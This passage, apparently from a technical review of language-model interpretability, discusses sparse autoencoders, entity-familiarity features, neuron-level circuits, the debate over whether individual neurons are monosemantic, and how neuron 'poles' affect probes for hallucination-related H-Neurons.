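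Researchers can find a direction by comparing two labelled groups, as Zahraei and colleagues did. To find many directions without labels, they train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It turns a vector $x$ from the model into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b$$

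The function $g$ typically replaces negative values with zero. Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most of the features at zero for any given token. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and researchers work out its meaning from the texts that activate its feature.

An autoencoder never rebuilds its input vector exactly, so part of the model's activity remains unexplained. It can also split a concept into several narrower features, and a general feature can stop responding to cases that a narrower one covers.

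### Features for known and unknown names

The autoencoder study most relevant to hallucination is *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names into known and unknown by whether the models could recall facts about them. They then looked for features that were active more often on one group than the other in all four categories, which rules out features that respond only to, say, famous athletes.

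They found some features that were active mainly on known names and others active mainly on unknown ones. To test their effect, they added the corresponding directions to the residual stream of the chat model. Gemma 2 2B refused nearly every question when they added the "unknown" direction. When they added the "known" direction, it refused less often and made up facts about people and films it didn't know. They used randomly chosen features as a control. They also found that these directions disrupt the attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt.

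Familiarity can confound a search for neurons that track falsehood, but here it seems to be part of what determines whether the model answers. The result also fits the over-compliance hypothesis, since the model refused less and guessed more. The experiment doesn't show that autoencoder features are better than neurons for this purpose, because a few well-chosen neurons might have had the same effect.

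### Neurons as parts of a circuit

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) directly compares neurons with autoencoder features. It uses the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and a grammar task in which the model must continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". For each of four kinds of sentence, it ranks neurons or features on 300 pairs of examples and tests the top-ranked ones on another 40. The autoencoders have eight features for every dimension of their input vectors.

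The researchers used mean ablation to test whether the top-ranked units were sufficient for the task and whether they were necessary, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two units. About 200 feed-forward neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, and circuits built from autoencoder features were no smaller. Results for two Gemma 2 models also supported this conclusion.

Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons because of two choices. Researchers had usually treated the entries of a layer's output as its neurons, and using the activations before the down-projection instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also changed the ranking method, from integrated gradients to a form of relevance propagation. With integrated gradients, neurons still did somewhat worse than autoencoder features, so whether the two tie depends on the ranking method.

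Their second experiment used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they traced the answer to 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Scaling the groups changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. A single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

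The scaling test is less strict than it sounds, because the researchers chose one factor between −4 and 4 for each group. They also left 234 of the 257 neurons out of the explanation, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Still, the experiment shows that single neurons can have specific, understandable effects, though not that faithfulness has a circuit as small as the one for "is" and "are", where the model does the same simple task in every example.

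### Does each neuron have one job?

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and researchers at the AI company Goodfire call these two sides its poles. The positive pole adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and the negative pole subtracts it. In an informal essay published in October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

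Cammarata helped develop the idea of superposition and now thinks the field misread much of the evidence for it. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He argues that it detects a V shape, which both have. He thinks "recursive generalization" explains most other neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. In this process, a neuron that detects one thing gradually comes to detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

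Silencing a neuron whose functions are an arbitrary mixture could harm any of the model's abilities. The side effects should be easier to predict if the functions all derive from a single one.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. He calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. The figure also isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that his team at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, because that result came from an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The model hasn't changed, so the increase must come from better tools, looser criteria or both.

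Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on the study of known and unknown names, suspects that the criteria are too loose. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he calls the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks several of its examples still look like neurons with multiple meanings. He also worries that researchers could understand part of what a neuron does without being sure they had understood all of it.

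Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some independent support for the claim in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream rather than only at the texts that activate them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim, because a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread across many neurons even if each one has a clear meaning.

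The number of neurons at work on each token is another obstacle to short lists. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and tests this on a model that sends each token to a few of its many small feed-forward networks. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen networks raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%.

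inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 models. Within each family of ordinary models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the actual number rose. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. If Gemma 3 4B lies between those percentages, it needs roughly 75,000 to 130,000 neurons for each token, whereas its list of H-Neurons has about 35. The H-Neurons could still have a special role, but they can be only a tiny part of what produces any particular answer.

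Neurons might also behave differently on unusual inputs. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that this research is partly meant to anticipate problems nobody has seen yet, so the choice of test prompts matters. For example, many hallucinations involve obscure names that a sample of ordinary text would rarely include.

Even if Cammarata is right, an H-Neuron's single function could be something other than tracking falsehood, such as detecting unfamiliar surnames or marking the start of an answer.

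### Poles and the H-Neuron method

CETT discards the sign of an activation, so it merges a neuron's two poles. Suppose the positive pole responds to unfamiliar surnames and the negative pole to dates. If wrong answers contain more unfamiliar surnames, the probe may select the neuron, but the noise from dates will make the neuron look less predictive than its positive pole alone.

Scaling has a similar problem. Multiplying the activation by 3 turns 0.6 into 1.8 and −0.6 into −1.8, so the neuron adds three times as much of its output vector on an unfamiliar surname and subtracts three times as much on a date. The two changes could have opposite effects on the error rate and cancel out.

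Keeping the sign in the score, as Vaddi and Vaddi do, solves only part of the problem. A linear probe gives each neuron one weight, so if a positive activation counts as evidence of an error, a negative one has to count as evidence against it. A better solution is to give the probe two inputs per neuron:

$$z^{+} = \max(z, 0), \qquad z^{-} = \max(-z, 0)$$

The probe could then select one pole and ignore the other, and researchers could scale the selected pole alone. For Gemma 3 4B, this would double the number of inputs to 696,320, which makes it even more important to test the selected poles on new data. Not every neuron needs to be split, since some may have nearly all their effect through one pole.

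### What a list of neurons leaves out

A list of H-Neurons gives each neuron's position and its weight in a probe. To explain how the neurons affect faithfulness, researchers would also need to know what each one responds to, what it writes to the residual stream, and how it connects to the others.

It would be easy to do a first check of what these neurons respond to in Llama-3.1-8B, because Gao and colleagues list only about nine neurons for Llama, and automatic descriptions already exist for the neurons of the model's instruction-tuned version. Each description is the best of 20 candidates, judged by how well a second model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. If the nine descriptions mentioned rare names or the start of an answer, that would strongly suggest that the neurons don't track falsehood itself.

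But the texts that activate a neuron don't always reveal what it does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of this model that adds the word "John" to the residual stream when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. Because the neuron works through its negative pole, a researcher who looked only at the words its output vector promotes would miss this effect too.

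To interpret a neuron's output, researchers can multiply its output vector by the model's final matrix, as Zahraei and colleagues did with their direction. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's weights into several directions, each of which strongly affects only a small set of tokens. For 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B, they had a language model describe each direction and write texts that matched the description. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of the descriptions produced texts that activated the neuron more than neutral texts did, compared with 33% to 49% of descriptions based on autoencoder features. Avrahamy and colleagues think most neurons mix several concepts, which seems to conflict with Cammarata's estimate. The paper's method doesn't settle the question, because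 it looks for 50 directions in every weight vector, regardless of how many functions the neuron has.

Knowing what neurons respond to and write can also help researchers choose which ones to test. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons this way instead of training a probe on labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. For faithfulness, researchers could choose neurons that respond to a conflict between a document and what the model remembers, then test whether those neurons predict unfaithful answers.

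Arora and colleagues measure the connections between neurons by estimating how much of the answer's score passes from one to another. If a neuron contributes 0.4 to the score and a quarter of its activation comes from an earlier neuron, the connection between them carries 0.1. This method could show whether H-Neurons receive a signal about an unfamiliar name and pass it on to the neurons that produce the guess. The resulting map might be very large. Even for choosing between "is" and "are", Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the model's normal performance.
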